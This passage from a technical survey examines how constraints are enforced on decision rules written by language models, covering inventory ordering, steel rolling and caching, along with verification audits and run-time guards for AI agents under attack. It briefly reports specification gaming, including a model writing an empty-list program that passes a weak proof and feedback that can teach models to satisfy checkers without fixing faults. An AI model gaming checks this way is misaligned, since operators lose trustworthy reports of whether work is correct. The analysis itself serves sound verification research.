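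Requiring the ordering rule to be monotone usually adds little to the cost. A simpler rule uses one cut-off and one target per period and orders as close to the target as the limit allows, so it never orders more when there is more stock. In the example with a limit of 65, it costs 0.123% more than the best rule. Over 4,860 test problems with uniform, geometric, Poisson or normal demand, the average extra cost for each type of demand ranged from 0.00% to 0.24%, and the worst case was about 2%. Another monotone rule might cost less, so these figures may overstate the added cost of requiring monotonicity.

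The 0.24% figure for geometric demand is also doubtful. It includes demand patterns for which the best rule never needed more than one cut-off and target per period. The simpler rule should match the best rule exactly for those patterns, but the reported gap is about 0.2%. Numerical error probably accounts for most of it.

Requiring a threshold can also exclude a good rule. *Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models* shows that in a lost-sales system, ordering the same amount every period becomes close to optimal as the lead time grows. Baek explains that current stock is then a weaker guide to what the shop will need when the order arrives. A constant order is monotone, but it has no stock level above which ordering stops. In the simulations by Huang and colleagues, with lead times of one to four periods, the constant order was the cheapest of the five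 textbook rules in only one of 96 scenarios. Baek tested lead times of five to ten periods. At the longer ones, a rule that alternates at random between two fixed order sizes beat the capped base-stock rule, but the rule from GPT-5.6 Sol, which stops ordering once projected stock is high enough, cost at least 2.5% less than either.

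## Where do the checks sit in the automated search?

An operator can enforce a constraint at six places between the first request to a language model and the order that reaches the supplier. A limit of 22 cans per order shows how the places differ.

| Place | How the operator enforces the limit |
|---|---|
| Prompt and template | Ask the model for a rule that never orders more than 22 cans |
| Decoding | Let the model produce only programs that end in `return min(22, ...)` |
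| Rejection and repair | Discard a rule whose orders can exceed 22, and send the model the error |
| Training reward | Give no reward in training for a rule whose orders can exceed 22 |
| Gate before deployment | Install a finished rule only with a proof of the limit |
| Run-time guard | Check each order as the rule places it, and replace any above 22 |

### The prompt and the template

An instruction in a prompt adds only a few words to each call, but the model may not follow it. The prompt still strongly influences what the model proposes. Huang and colleagues give their model a folder for each product containing a description of the problem, 100 days of past demand, a script that scores rules, and five textbook rules with tuned constants. The model works as a coding agent that reads these files, writes its own rules and runs the script.

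Both rules from the two long searches extend the capped base-stock rule, which was the cheapest of the five textbook rules in 86 of 96 scenarios. Huang and colleagues suggest that it is hard to beat with a fundamentally different rule. Its inclusion in the folder as an example probably also influenced the result.

A prompt can also give the model trusted code to call. Gallego supplied functions that find the shortest path, aim a beam and convert coordinates, so the model could focus on strategy and had fewer chances to make a mistake.

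A template gives a guarantee only if trusted code enforces it, for example by clipping the output of the model's formula. OpenEvolve's markers gave no guarantee because the tool did not enforce them.

### Decoding limited to a grammar

A language model writes a program one token (a short piece of text, such as a word fragment or symbol) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. A constrained decoder parses the partial program at each step, sets the probability of any token that cannot lead to a program the grammar permits to zero, and rescales the rest. If the grammar lists the functions a rule may call and `open` is not among them, the model cannot write a call to `open`.

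Every program finished this way fits the grammar, just as every PIRL program fitted its sketch, so the system wastes no calls on syntax errors. But most grammars still allow trivial programs such as `return 1000000`, and an ordinary grammar cannot ensure that a name has a value before the program uses it.

The operator needs control over the model's token probabilities, which a company that sells access to a model may not offer. The method also changes which programs the model tends to write. Suppose 90% of a model's programs open with a line that usually leads to a loop, and 10% open with a simple formula. The grammar permits both openings but forbids loops. One in a hundred programs with the first opening avoids a loop, and all programs with the second opening do.

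If the operator generated whole programs and discarded the invalid ones, 92% of the remaining programs would be simple formulas. The constrained decoder still produces the first opening 90% of the time, because that line is permitted. It then forces the program away from the loop and into continuations that have low probability under the model and may make poor rules.

Some systems put the grammar in the prompt instead. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a model annotate Python code for Nagini, a program that proves properties of such code. The prompt includes Nagini's grammar and an instruction to follow it strictly. The model can still break the grammar, and Nagini then has to report the error.

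### Rejection with a request for repair

The most common arrangement is to let the model write a program without restrictions and then check it. In Gallego's system, a program that fails the syntax check or crashes in the 50-step trial goes back to the model with the error message added to the prompt. The model gets up to three attempts.

Every program that survives satisfies the check, but a round of the search may end with no valid program. If 70% of attempts pass and attempts are independent, three attempts all fail 2.7% of the time. Repairs are not really independent, since an error message can help the model or leave it repeating the same mistake. The main drawback is extra calls to the model, so it makes sense to run the checks that take little compute first.

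The effect of a rejection on the next proposal depends on what the model learns from it. Gallego tested a related question by varying the feedback the model received after each full evaluation. One version gave it only the average reward, while the other added four measures of the group's results, such as how equally the characters shared the apples and how long the apples lasted.

In the game Cleanup, having too few cleaners can produce the same average reward as having too many, but the two problems need opposite corrections. The extra measures distinguish them, because apples run out early when there are too few cleaners and rewards become unequal when there are too many.

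With the extra measures, the group's reward per step rose from 1.79 to 2.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs and from 1.14 to 1.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's. These programs adjusted the number of cleaners to the pollution, whereas those written from the reward alone used a fixed number. In the other game, where the reward already indicated how to improve, the extra measures made almost no difference. Each version had only three runs and their ranges overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

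A result of "rejected" alone also leaves out the cause of a failure. For the faulty emergency order described earlier, a solver can report two stock positions between which the order rises. This shows the model where the fault is and which way to correct it.

Feedback can also teach the model to satisfy the checker without fixing the rule. For example, if the feedback is that an order can be too large, the easiest change is to clip the output, which leaves the underlying fault in place.

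### VeriGuard's loop of tests and proofs

VeriGuard uses a longer repair loop to protect AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a database. A user writes a restriction in ordinary language, such as "the agent may not email anyone outside the company." A model then writes a Python function that permits or denies each action, along with a list of conditions the function must satisfy.

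The system next looks for ambiguities in the request and the conditions, and the user resolves them. If no user is available, the system chooses the most plausible reading. A model then writes a set of tests, and the function is corrected until it passes them all or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The proof comes last because it takes the most computation. A model turns the conditions into preconditions, which must hold before a call, and postconditions, which must hold after it. For Tilted-PIC, the precondition could be that the inventory position is between 0 and 100, and the postcondition that the order is between 0 and 22. Nagini tries to prove that every call that meets the precondition also meets the postcondition. If it fails, its error or counterexample goes back to the model, again up to a maximum number of rounds. An operator has to refuse any function that still lacks a proof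 after the last round.

It is hard to tell how much the proofs contribute. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53.5% of attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded. The first generated function cut this to about 10%, and later stages cut it to zero before formal verification began. Asking a language model whether each action complied with the policy also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed fewer tasks. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether proofs prevent attacks that tests would miss.

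Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model writes the conditions, so the proof is useful only if the user has confirmed that the conditions express the original request.

### A reward for valid rules

The checks so far leave the model itself unchanged. Huang and colleagues also train theirs, a compact model called GLM-4.7-Flash, to write better rules in the first place. In their theory, a rule π earns a reward on a training problem x according to

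r(x, π) = 1 if g(π) = 1 and π costs less than every baseline on x, and 0 otherwise

The baselines are the five textbook rules. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem four times and makes the successful attempts more likely relative to the failed ones. If all four receive the same reward, the algorithm has no difference in reward to use for training.

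The training used only ten problems, selected because a larger model had already beaten the baselines on them, and the listed settings give only five updates with eight attempts each. The eight processors are expensive, but the operator can use the trained model for many products.

A model trained with this reward can still write an invalid rule. The reward is also zero both for a program that crashes and for a valid rule that costs slightly too much, so it doesn't separate invalid programs from valid rules that fall short on performance. Huang and colleagues chose a yes-or-no reward because it gives a stable signal and its average can be read as a probability of success.

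It is also unclear whether the experiments tested g at all. The section on training describes a reward of 1 "if and only if the submitted policy improves upon the best baseline" and doesn't mention validity. The appendix with the training settings lists the reward only as "Binary {0,1}". Another appendix contains sample rules and code but no validity test.

The sample rule for salad dressing counts only the first of the orders on the way. Like the soft-drinks rule, it suggests that any test for "inventory-consistent" was lenient. The simulator would enforce "executable" by itself, because a program that crashes has no cost to compare. Huang and colleagues describe no mechanism for the other parts of g.

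### What the training theorem covers

Theorem 1 of InvEvolve states that training concentrates the model's output on good rules. A rule is good if it has g = 1 and its probability of earning the reward on a random training problem is at least some threshold τ. Let γ be the difference between τ and the highest such probability among all other rules, and assume that γ is positive. After K training steps,

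share of other rules / share of good rules ≤ R₀ · exp(−η(Kγ − 2ε))

Here R₀ is the ratio before training, η is the step size, and ε limits the accumulated error in the estimated success probabilities.

Suppose that 1% of the model's rules are good at the start, so R₀ = 99, and that η = 1, γ = 0.2 and ε = 0. The theorem then guarantees a good share of at least 2.7% after five steps, 50% after 23 and 99.5% after 50. (These values are for illustration.)

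The theorem applies to a simplified model of training in which each step multiplies the probability of every complete rule by exp(η × its estimated success), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. GRPO instead adjusts the weights that determine the probability of each token, so making one program more likely also changes the probability of many others. It also tries only eight programs per step, while the simplified model requires a reasonable estimate for every rule the language model might write.

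Huang and colleagues state that their equation is an analytical proxy for GRPO, not an exact description of it. The theorem shows that rewarding valid, successful rules would have the intended effect if training followed this equation, but it does not cover new products. Success on the test problems fell when training continued past its best point, which they attribute to overfitting.

### A second gate, for performance

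A rule that never orders anything would leave the shop empty, but it trivially passes the checks on form because it reads only permitted data, stays within every limit and never orders more when the stock rises.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in rules that permit or deny the actions of AI agents. Before the rules go into use, the solver Z3 searches for a situation in which they would violate a safety requirement. If it finds one, a model revises the rules, and an easy way to pass the check is to forbid more actions. Three models each wrote a set of rules this way without human review, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded under each set. But the agent completed 53% of its ordinary tasks under one set and 32% and 28% under the others, compared with 77% with no rules.

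A valid rule therefore needs a separate test of performance. Huang and colleagues describe a test that an operator repeats each period, for example every month. The operator chooses one of the textbook rules as a reference. The system then replays past demand under both the candidate and the reference, and calculates how much the candidate would have saved on average.

Some of that saving may be luck, so the system subtracts a radius, an allowance for sampling error, to get a lower confidence bound. Future demand may also differ from past demand, so the bound has to reach a further margin, ξ:

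average saving − radius ≥ ξ

If a candidate saved $3 a day on average and the radius is $1, its lower bound is $2. It passes with ξ = $1.50 but fails with ξ = $2.50. In the passing case, it will save the shop at least 50 cents a day on average if both allowances are large enough.

The size of ξ is a judgement about the future. Huang and colleagues estimate it from earlier periods by comparing the savings replay predicted with the actual savings in the following weeks. They use the larger of two estimates, one based on recent errors and the other on signs that conditions have changed. They recommend reporting the settings behind such an estimate but do not report their own.

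The search keeps a current best rule, called the champion. A new candidate replaces the champion if it passes the test against the reference and beats the champion by a required amount. The model receives the results of earlier rounds before it writes the next candidate, so these checks influence which rules it proposes as well as which are accepted.

The system makes its final choice only from rules with g = 1, but the published condition for becoming champion does not require g = 1. An invalid rule could therefore become champion and influence later proposals, although the system could never install it.

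At the end of the search, the system installs the rule with the highest upper bound (its average saving plus the radius) among those in the pool that pass the test against the reference. If none passes, it installs the reference, so a failed search uses computing time but leaves the shop with a rule its owner already accepts.

### How much past data the gate needs

The formula for the radius is

radius = B · √(2 · ln(2N/δ) / m)

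B is the largest possible saving or loss on one replayed stretch of demand, called a path, and m is the number of paths. N is the number of comparisons, and δ is the permitted chance that at least one of them is misleading.

The starting pool holds the five textbook rules and the rule from the previous period, and evaluating it takes five comparisons with the reference. Each of the 60 rounds adds at most two more comparisons, one with the reference and one with the champion, so N is 5 + 2 × 60 = 125. With δ = 5% and m = 100, the radius is 41% of B. Reducing it to 5% of B takes about 6,800 paths. If each day counts as one path, as in the short experiments, that is almost 19 years of sales.

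Suppose the candidate saves $1.50 a day on average, but the two rules' costs can differ by as much as $50 on a single day. With 100 days of data, the radius is about $21. The shop would need 52 years of records just to bring it down to $1.50.

The radius is large only partly because there are many comparisons. With a single comparison it would still be 27% of B, because the formula makes almost no assumptions about how savings vary from day to day and so must cover the worst case.

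For short records, Huang and colleagues use a different radius. They group the daily savings into blocks of at least a week, because stock left over from one day affects the next, and measure how much the block averages vary. They then compute the radius using Student's t distribution, a standard method for small samples. A hundred days give about 14 blocks. With that many blocks and the same 5% error spread over 125 comparisons, the radius is about 1.26 times the standard deviation of the block averages, so a rule with steady savings can pass.

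They describe this radius as a practical screening heuristic and warn that it does not replace the formal radius. Their experiments use the heuristic for short records. Those results may be good, but they do not have the theory's guarantee.

### The 90% promotion guarantee

Theorem 2 gives the chance that a search promotes at least one candidate that is no worse than the reference and better than the champion of the moment. If each of J rounds has a chance of at least q of producing a rule good enough to certify, that chance is at least

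1 − δ − (1 − q)^J

With δ = 5% and J = 60, the guarantee is about 90% for q = 5% but 40% for q = 1%. In the experiments, the limit of 60 covers every command the model runs, including those that read files. If only 20 of the commands test new candidates, the guarantee for q = 5% falls to 59%.

The first of the theorem's three assumptions is that ξ limits the difference between replayed and future savings. A new competitor across the road could make this assumption false, even if the operator estimated ξ carefully from past years.

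The second assumption is that all the confidence bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. Huang and colleagues prove this for the formal radius if the data for each comparison are fresh, meaning they did not influence the choice of the candidate. But their scoring script evaluates rules on the same 100 days of data that the model receives and the tuner uses to choose constants. Holding back half the days would raise the formal radius to 58% of B, and those days would no longer be fresh once the model received results from them. Simulating demand avoids this problem because a simulator can generate thousands of new paths for each candidate.

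The third assumption is the value of q, which nobody can observe directly. A rule is certifiable only if its true saving in replay exceeds ξ by two radii, and it must beat the champion by a similar margin. With 100 paths, two radii are 83% of the largest possible saving, so q may well be zero. If it is, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement, but falling back to the reference still protects the shop as long as the other two assumptions hold.

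This protection weakens as the search is repeated. If each of twelve monthly searches has a 5% chance of misleading bounds, the theory guarantees only a 40% chance that all twelve installed rules are at least as good as their references. Raising that guarantee to 95% for the year requires a smaller δ each month, which increases the formal radius from 41% to 47% of B.

### A guard at run time

A run-time guard is trusted code that checks each action before it takes effect. Clipping an order is the simplest example and takes almost no time. The larger drawback of a guard is what happens after it blocks an action.

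Miculicich and colleagues measured this for AI agents under attack, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Warn the agent and let it make a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Warn the agent and also stop the call | 0% | 63.3% |

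An ordering rule cannot replan when it receives a warning. The nearest equivalent to the last row is for the guard to replace the refused order with the reference rule's order and record the case as feedback for the next search.

A guard designed for one setting may be far too strict in another. In the main tests of ActGov, for which people reviewed the rules, an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60% of its ordinary tasks in one benchmark, compared with 77% without a guard. With rules developed on a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of those tasks.

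A guard also depends on correct information about the current situation. VeriGuard uses a language model to extract the relevant facts from the agent's text, so a proved function can still return the wrong decision if the model extracts them incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues criticise this separation between the proof and the situations that arise at run time. ActGov uses the same fixed set of facts in its proofs and its guard, but a language model still fills in some of them. A shop's stock figures are already numbers, so its guard doesn't need this extraction step, but it still depends on an accurate stock count.

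Monotonicity is harder to enforce at run time, because it concerns pairs of states. A guard would have to run the rule again with slightly more and slightly less stock, and even then it would check only states near the current one.

A guard changes what the model proposes only if the evaluator includes it. If the evaluator leaves it out, the search may select a rule because its 30-can orders save money, even though the guard will replace all of those orders in the real shop. Including the guard makes the score reflect the orders the shop would actually place, but it also gives the model less reason to write its own limit.

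## What did an audit of 174 generated controllers catch and miss?

The steel-mill study by Siboni and colleagues applies nearly all the checks described so far to a single set of generated rules and reports in unusual detail where those checks failed.

### The search for a rolling rule

A typical job in the study starts with a steel slab 100 mm thick at 1,100 °C. The slab should end 10 mm thick at 900 °C, with its grains reduced from 200 to 12 micrometres. Before each pass through the rollers, the rule sets the reduction in thickness (0 to 50 mm, in steps of 0.1 mm), the waiting time and the rolling speed. A job lasts at most 25 passes. The physics simulator PyRolL calculates the forces on the mill and the new state of the steel.

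The rule also receives a mask, a list marking which actions are currently permitted. The mask permits a reduction only if it does not exceed any of three limits: the mill's limit for one pass, 70% of the present thickness, and the amount still to be removed.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) wrote the rules in 49 of the 52 main searches, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them in the other three. The best rule scored 55.5, and a simple hand-written one scored 41.0. Siboni and colleagues did not train a neural network for the same task, so the study cannot show whether readable rules perform better or worse than a black-box network.

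The audit covers 18 rules from the search that produced the best rule and 156 from a separate campaign of 160 rounds. The campaign was divided into 15 runs of 5, 5, 10, 5, 5, 10, 20 rounds and so on, with the longest lasting 40 rounds. This pattern, which Michael Luby and colleagues published in 1993, suits searches where the best run length isn't known in advance. The campaign's best rule scored 51.6.

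All 174 rules come from 16 runs in one simulated mill, and rules from the same run often share ideas and code. The counts below are therefore a poor guide to what another model or task would produce.

### Five layers of checks

The first layer walks the syntax tree and, without running the rule, makes 29 checks for problems such as file access, missing return statements and hidden memory. In the search that produced the best rule, this layer flagged a later candidate that kept its history in a global variable. It also raised false alarms, because one check did not recognise names defined inside a rule's nested helper functions.

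The second layer uses interval analysis to check the ranges of the three outputs. The third is a catalogue of 11 specifications for rolling steel, such as "never roll the slab thinner than its target". The fourth uses the solver Z3 to try to prove that a rule meets these specifications for every permitted input. The fifth, property-based testing, runs the rule on 207 inputs to check the specifications Z3 could not prove. Siboni and colleagues chose seven of the inputs by hand, including a slab only 0.1 mm above its target, and generated the rest at random.

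The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per rule and at most 0.24 seconds. That is fast enough to run on every candidate during a search, although Siboni and colleagues ran it afterwards and left its use during the search to future work.

| Specification | Rules for which Z3 proved it | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Never roll below the target thickness | 174 | |
| Never exceed the mill's limit for one pass | 174 | |
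| Never request a negative reduction | 174 | |
| Smaller grains never shorten the wait | 98 | |
| Higher force never raises the speed | 45 | Z3 found counterexamples for 2 rules |
| A thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction | 0 | 13 rules failed in tests |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | Tested only | 92 rules showed no response |

The table omits four specifications. The reduction must depend on thickness, the wait must depend on temperature or grain size, identical inputs must give identical actions, and small changes in the input must not cause sudden jumps in the action.

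More than half the rules never changed the speed in response to force or temperature on the test inputs. A rule with a constant speed trivially satisfies "higher force never raises the speed", so some of the 45 proofs may be for rules that ignore force. The catalogue needs the last specification in the table to catch such rules.

The corrected audit reported warnings but no errors. Rules with higher scores had slightly more warnings (rank correlation 0.16), so an operator can't use the number of warnings to predict how well a rule performs.

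### What the three safety proofs cover

The audit proved three properties for all 174 rules, but they follow almost directly from the mask. Every rule picks its reduction from the mask with array operations or similar code that the audit's translator cannot turn into logical formulas, so Z3 cannot analyse how a rule makes this choice. Z3 only proves that any reduction the mask permits satisfies the three properties, which is nearly true by the mask's definition.

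The audit checks whether a rule picks a permitted reduction only on the 207 test inputs, so a rule that passes could still pick a forbidden one on other inputs. If trusted code in the mill refused every reduction outside the mask, the three guarantees would hold for any rule, even an unaudited one.

The proofs also establish only partial correctness. A program is partially correct if every answer it returns meets the specification, and totally correct if it also always returns an answer. An ordering rule that crashes on every input is partially correct under the specification "never orders more than 22 cans", because it never returns an order.

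This gap mattered in the steel study. When Siboni and colleagues simulated a mill that could take off 60 mm in one pass, the rules from one run tried to read past the end of the 501-entry mask, which stops at 50 mm. The rules crashed in five simulated jobs, and the published averages leave those jobs out. The proofs assumed a limit between 20 and 50 mm, but even a proof that covered 60 mm would not have ruled out a crash.

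### The rule that stopped rolling

A rule can also return an action every time but never finish the job. Siboni and colleagues tested the rules on 42 jobs unlike those used in the search, with thicker slabs, thinner targets or different mill limits, and the best rule stalled on five.

Near the end of a job, this rule makes a finishing pass if the slab is thin enough. Otherwise, it calculates the reduction as

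thickness × (1 − e^(−strain))

where the strain is 0.8 or 0.4 if the grains are too coarse and 0.1 if they are already fine enough. At a thickness of 5.400015 mm, the slab missed the cut-off for the finishing pass by a floating-point margin. With a strain of 0.1, the formula gives a reduction of about 0.5 mm. The simulator treats any reduction below 1 mm as no pass at all, so the slab stayed as it was, and the rule went on requesting passes that were too small to count. Every one of these requests satisfied the three proved properties.

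On the six jobs with thin targets, the best rule averaged −17.2 and the hand-written rule averaged 33.1. On the six jobs that changed several conditions at once, the best rule averaged 26.9 and the hand-written rule averaged 59.5. The stalls probably caused the best rule's low scores, although the published averages don't separate them from other faults. Over all 42 jobs, the best rule still scored slightly higher, averaging 41.8 against 37.2.

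No specification in the catalogue required progress. Siboni and colleagues suggest one that would have flagged the stall:

*If at least 1 mm remains and the mask permits a reduction of 1 mm, the rule must request at least 1 mm.*

The thin targets in the unfamiliar jobs were only 2 to 4 mm, below the 5 to 15 mm that the audit assumes, but the same fault also occurs within that range. With a target of 5 mm and a slab of 7.00 mm, the best rule requests 2.0 mm and finishes the job. At 7.05 mm it requests 0.7 mm, which the simulator ignores. A check of the suggested specification could have found that state before anyone tried an unfamiliar job.

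But random tests would probably have missed it. Judging by the excerpt that Siboni and colleagues print, the rule requests less than 1 mm with more than 1 mm remaining only when the slab is thinner than about 10.5 mm and its grains are already fine enough. At most one in 5,000 of the audit's random inputs meets both conditions, so a set of 200 has at most about a 4% chance of including one.

Siboni and colleagues say that Z3 could check the new specification with the same simplified mask used for the safety properties. This may produce many false alarms, because the mask permits reductions below 1 mm. If the translation doesn't capture how a rule chooses among the permitted reductions, Z3 can't rule out a stall even for a rule that never stalls. A useful proof would need a better translator or rules written in a form the current one can handle.

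The suggested line also allows a rule to remove exactly 1 mm per pass. That rule would need 90 passes to take a slab from 100 mm to 10 mm, but the job ends after 25. Ruling out such a rule requires a further specification, such as a limit on the number of passes.

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). *Soteria* (2026) presents a system that checks AI agents' plans before they run, and it lists progress as a separate requirement. Its verifier must show both that a plan follows the user's policies and that it cannot get stuck at any intermediate state.

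Simulation is another way to avoid the stall. Siboni and colleagues selected four rules from the first pool, simulated all four on each new job and used the one with the best result. This raised the average over the 42 jobs from 41.8 to 58.7, and the average for thin targets from −17.2 to 49.1. A stalled job gets a poor score, so the method needs no progress specification, but it works only if the simulator predicts the real mill well.

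### Safe actions with unsafe effects

In simulation, the best rule broke the mill's limits on force or torque (the turning force on the rollers) 13 times, compared with 4 times for the hand-written rule. None of these breaches violated a safety specification, because the specifications limit the requested reduction, not the resulting force.

The rule sets a low speed when the force reading is above 70% of the limit of 4 million newtons. A reader could easily mistake this for sufficient protection, but the force in the next pass also depends on how much the rollers squeeze the slab and how hot the steel is. Before the first pass, the rule has no force reading, only a placeholder of −100.

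The reward includes penalties for straining the equipment, but evidently a rule can gain more elsewhere than it loses to those penalties. An operator who treats the limits as absolute therefore can't rely on the total score and has to count breaches separately.

To prove that a rule never exceeds the force limit, a checker would need formulas for the rolling process as well as for the code. A model of the physics simple enough for a solver might be inaccurate, in which case the proof would not hold for the real mill.

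### Specifications that a useless program satisfies

The stall and the force breaches both occurred because the specifications were correct but left out something the operator needed. A worse rule could easily pass the whole catalogue. Suppose the requested reduction rises smoothly from 0.1 mm for the thinnest slab to 0.9 mm for the thickest, without ever exceeding what the mask permits. This rule never rolls below the target and never requests a smaller reduction for a thicker slab than for a thinner one. With a sensible choice of wait and speed, it can satisfy all 11 specifications, but no slab ever gets thinner.

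A language model can find such gaps by itself. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether models can write programs together with proofs, includes a task to sort a list of numbers and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number was in the input and occurred once in the result. The model wrote a program that returns an empty list for every input. An empty list is in order, and it meets the second condition because no number occurs in it once, so the proof checker correctly accepted the program.

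Generated specifications can be too weak and too strict at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a method that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves other characters alone. The model's specification required only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so turning every "b" into "Q" would have satisfied it. The specification also excluded inputs such as "+", which the method handles correctly, yet the verifier reported no errors.

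If a model writes the specification after seeing the code, it may copy the code's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models incorrect programs and a description of what the programs should do. The models wrote a syntactically correct specification that matched the description for only about a quarter of these programs. Verification failed more often than it passed a faulty program, but passing a faulty program is more dangerous because the operator receives a proof and has no reason to look further.

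Test cases with known answers can expose a weak specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications and other annotations for 110 programs. In one example, the specification wrongly allowed results below −1. The verifier accepted the code, but the test cases revealed the mistake. The same method works for decision rules if someone deliberately writes a few bad ones, such as the rule that never requests a full millimetre, and checks that the specifications reject them.

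In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) disputes an older claim by the software engineer Anthony Hall that the mathematics of writing specifications is easy. Donaldson has found writing them harder than Hall suggests. The steel study partly supports both views. The missing progress requirement takes one line of simple arithmetic, but it was proposed only after a rule was seen to stall.

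### False proofs from the audit tool

Running the audit tool on 174 rules also exposed five defects in the tool itself, which Siboni and colleagues fixed before compiling the final results. Two caused false alarms. The first was that the tester generated masks for the wait and the speed that were one entry too short, so 11 rules that used the last entry appeared to break safety specifications. The second was that the masks permitted a wait and a speed of zero, which the real mask forbids, so 11 other rules that chose the smallest permitted value appeared to leave the allowed range. Another two defects made the tool crash, once on the hand-written rule.

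The fifth defect produced false proofs. When the translator could not convert a line into a formula, it sometimes kept the variable's earlier value. For example, a rule might first set the reduction to zero and then replace it with a value chosen from the mask. The translator converted only the first line, so Z3 analysed a rule in which the reduction was always zero. Because a constant zero never falls as the slab gets thicker, Z3 proved that the reduction was monotone.

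This happened for the best rule, although its request drops from 2.0 mm to 0.7 mm as the slab goes from 7.00 to 7.05 mm. An earlier version of the paper listed the property as proved for this rule. The tool had reported the same proof for 63 rules and a counterexample for 45 others. After the correction, it reported neither for any rule and left all 174 to testing.

A mistake in another specification had a similar effect. The tool was supposed to check that smaller grains never shorten the wait, but it compared a fixed formula with itself instead of examining the rule, so it reported the property as proved for all 174 rules. The corrected tool proves it for 98, though it may also hold for some of the other 76.

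In both cases Z3 gave correct answers, but about formulas that did not describe the rules. Solvers can also make errors themselves. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a record of dozens of soundness bugs in Z3, which are bugs that can make it accept something false. Philipp himself found such bugs in five solvers, including Z3, and in three programs that check solvers' proofs.

A solver's mistakes are most dangerous when it reports that a formula has no solution. If it wrongly claims that a rule orders more at 20 cans than at 19, anyone can catch the mistake by running the rule on both, but a false claim that no such pair exists gives the operator no specific case to test. The scoring of SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools, reflects this difference. According to *A Formal Semantics for Java Symbolic Evaluation using Large-Block Encoding* (2026), a tool loses 16 points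 for calling a safe program unsafe and 32 for calling an unsafe program safe.

Philipp's remedy is to require a certificate, a step-by-step proof that a small separate program can check. AI agents wrote his checkers, and other verification tools proved them correct. An early version still passed verification after someone had swapped its two exit commands, which made it print "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Tests that deliberately altered the code exposed this gap in what the proof covered.

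A certificate would not have prevented the false proofs in the steel study, because the formulas had no solution. The error was in the translation from Python, which Philipp's system only partly checks for the programs it verifies. For the best rule, a simpler test would have caught the error by comparing the results of the Python code and the translated formula on the same inputs. For a 7.00 mm slab with a 5 mm target, the code requests 2.0 mm and the formula gives zero.

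Siboni and colleagues instead made the translator discard a variable unless it can determine the variable's value on every path through the code. The tool now proves less and sends rules it cannot follow to testing. But their paper reports no independent check of the corrected translator, so the remaining 98 and 45 monotonicity proofs depend on code in which the same team had already found serious errors.

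## How much performance do the restrictions cost?

A restriction can't improve the best rule available, because every rule that satisfies it was already available. If the best ordering rule sometimes orders 30 cans, a limit of 22 excludes it. Discarding an invalid candidate can also lose a good idea. For example, a program that crashes on an empty sales history might contain a better formula than any valid program found so far.

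But a search rarely finds the best rule available. It tries perhaps a hundred programs and keeps the best, so a restriction that removes mostly bad programs leaves more attempts for good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 free-form programs saves the shop $10 a day, one in 20 restricted programs saves $8, and the rest save nothing. After 50 programs, a free search saves $2.20 a day on average and a restricted search saves $7.40. After 1,000 programs, the averages are $9.90 and $8. A restriction's effect on savings therefore depends on how many programs the search tries as well as on which rules are excluded.

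### Cache rules with more and less freedom

Dwivedula and colleagues repeated their first cache experiment but gave the model far less freedom. An existing rule picked eight items that the cache might evict, and the model wrote only the function that chose among them. This function could use each item's size, request count, time of entry and time of last use, and could compare them with the rest of the cache. One search started from first-in, first-out (FIFO) and the other from least recently used (LRU), which evicts the item that has gone unused the longest.

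| Rule | Improvement over FIFO on ten recordings |
|---|---|
| Free code, best of 50 rounds, after manual repair | 1.2% to 13.66% |
| Free code from a coding agent, best of ten | 0.2% to 23% |
| Best choice among eight items picked by LRU | 0.05% to 7.76% |
| LRU alone | 0.04% to 7.53% |
| Best choice among eight items picked by FIFO | 0.01% to 0.19% |

None of the narrow rules had a memory fault, but they hardly improved on the rules they started from. With FIFO, this may be because a popular item that the function spares remains one of the oldest in the cache, and so takes up one of the eight places next time. Once popular items fill all eight places, the function has to evict one of them, so it can never protect more than seven items.

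The gains from free code are less certain, because the agent's best rule was among those that broke the simulator's conditions. The paper's appendix also puts the gains of the agent's rules at 36.4% to 46.8%, which doesn't match the 0.2% to 23% in the main text. The experiment compares two extremes. Dwivedula and colleagues did not run their own system, Vulcan, on these ten recordings, so the table can't show how much Vulcan's intermediate level of restriction reduces performance.

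### Renting cheap machines

Vulcan was compared directly with free search on the scheduling of spot machines. Each computing job has a deadline, and at each step the scheduler uses a cheap spot machine, uses a more expensive but reliable one, or waits. A "greedy" scheduler uses spot machines whenever it can, and otherwise waits until further waiting would risk missing the deadline. Savings are relative to this scheduler and averaged over 21,600 simulated jobs.

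Both searches ran for 100 rounds with the same models. The free search could rewrite the whole scheduler, while in Vulcan the model could write only a decision function in the restricted language Anvil, with listeners supplying data about the past.

| Scheduler | Average saving per job |
|---|---|
| Uniform Progress, the best hand-written rule | about $1.50 |
| Vulcan without listeners | about $2.70 |
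| Free search | $4.31 |
| Vulcan with listeners | $7.12 |

(The two approximate figures follow from ratios in the paper.)

Uniform Progress pays for a reliable machine whenever a job falls behind a steady pace. It cost more than the greedy scheduler on 52% of the jobs, because it plans for worst-case spot availability even when spot machines have been available for hours. Vulcan's rule sets the waiting time based on recent availability.

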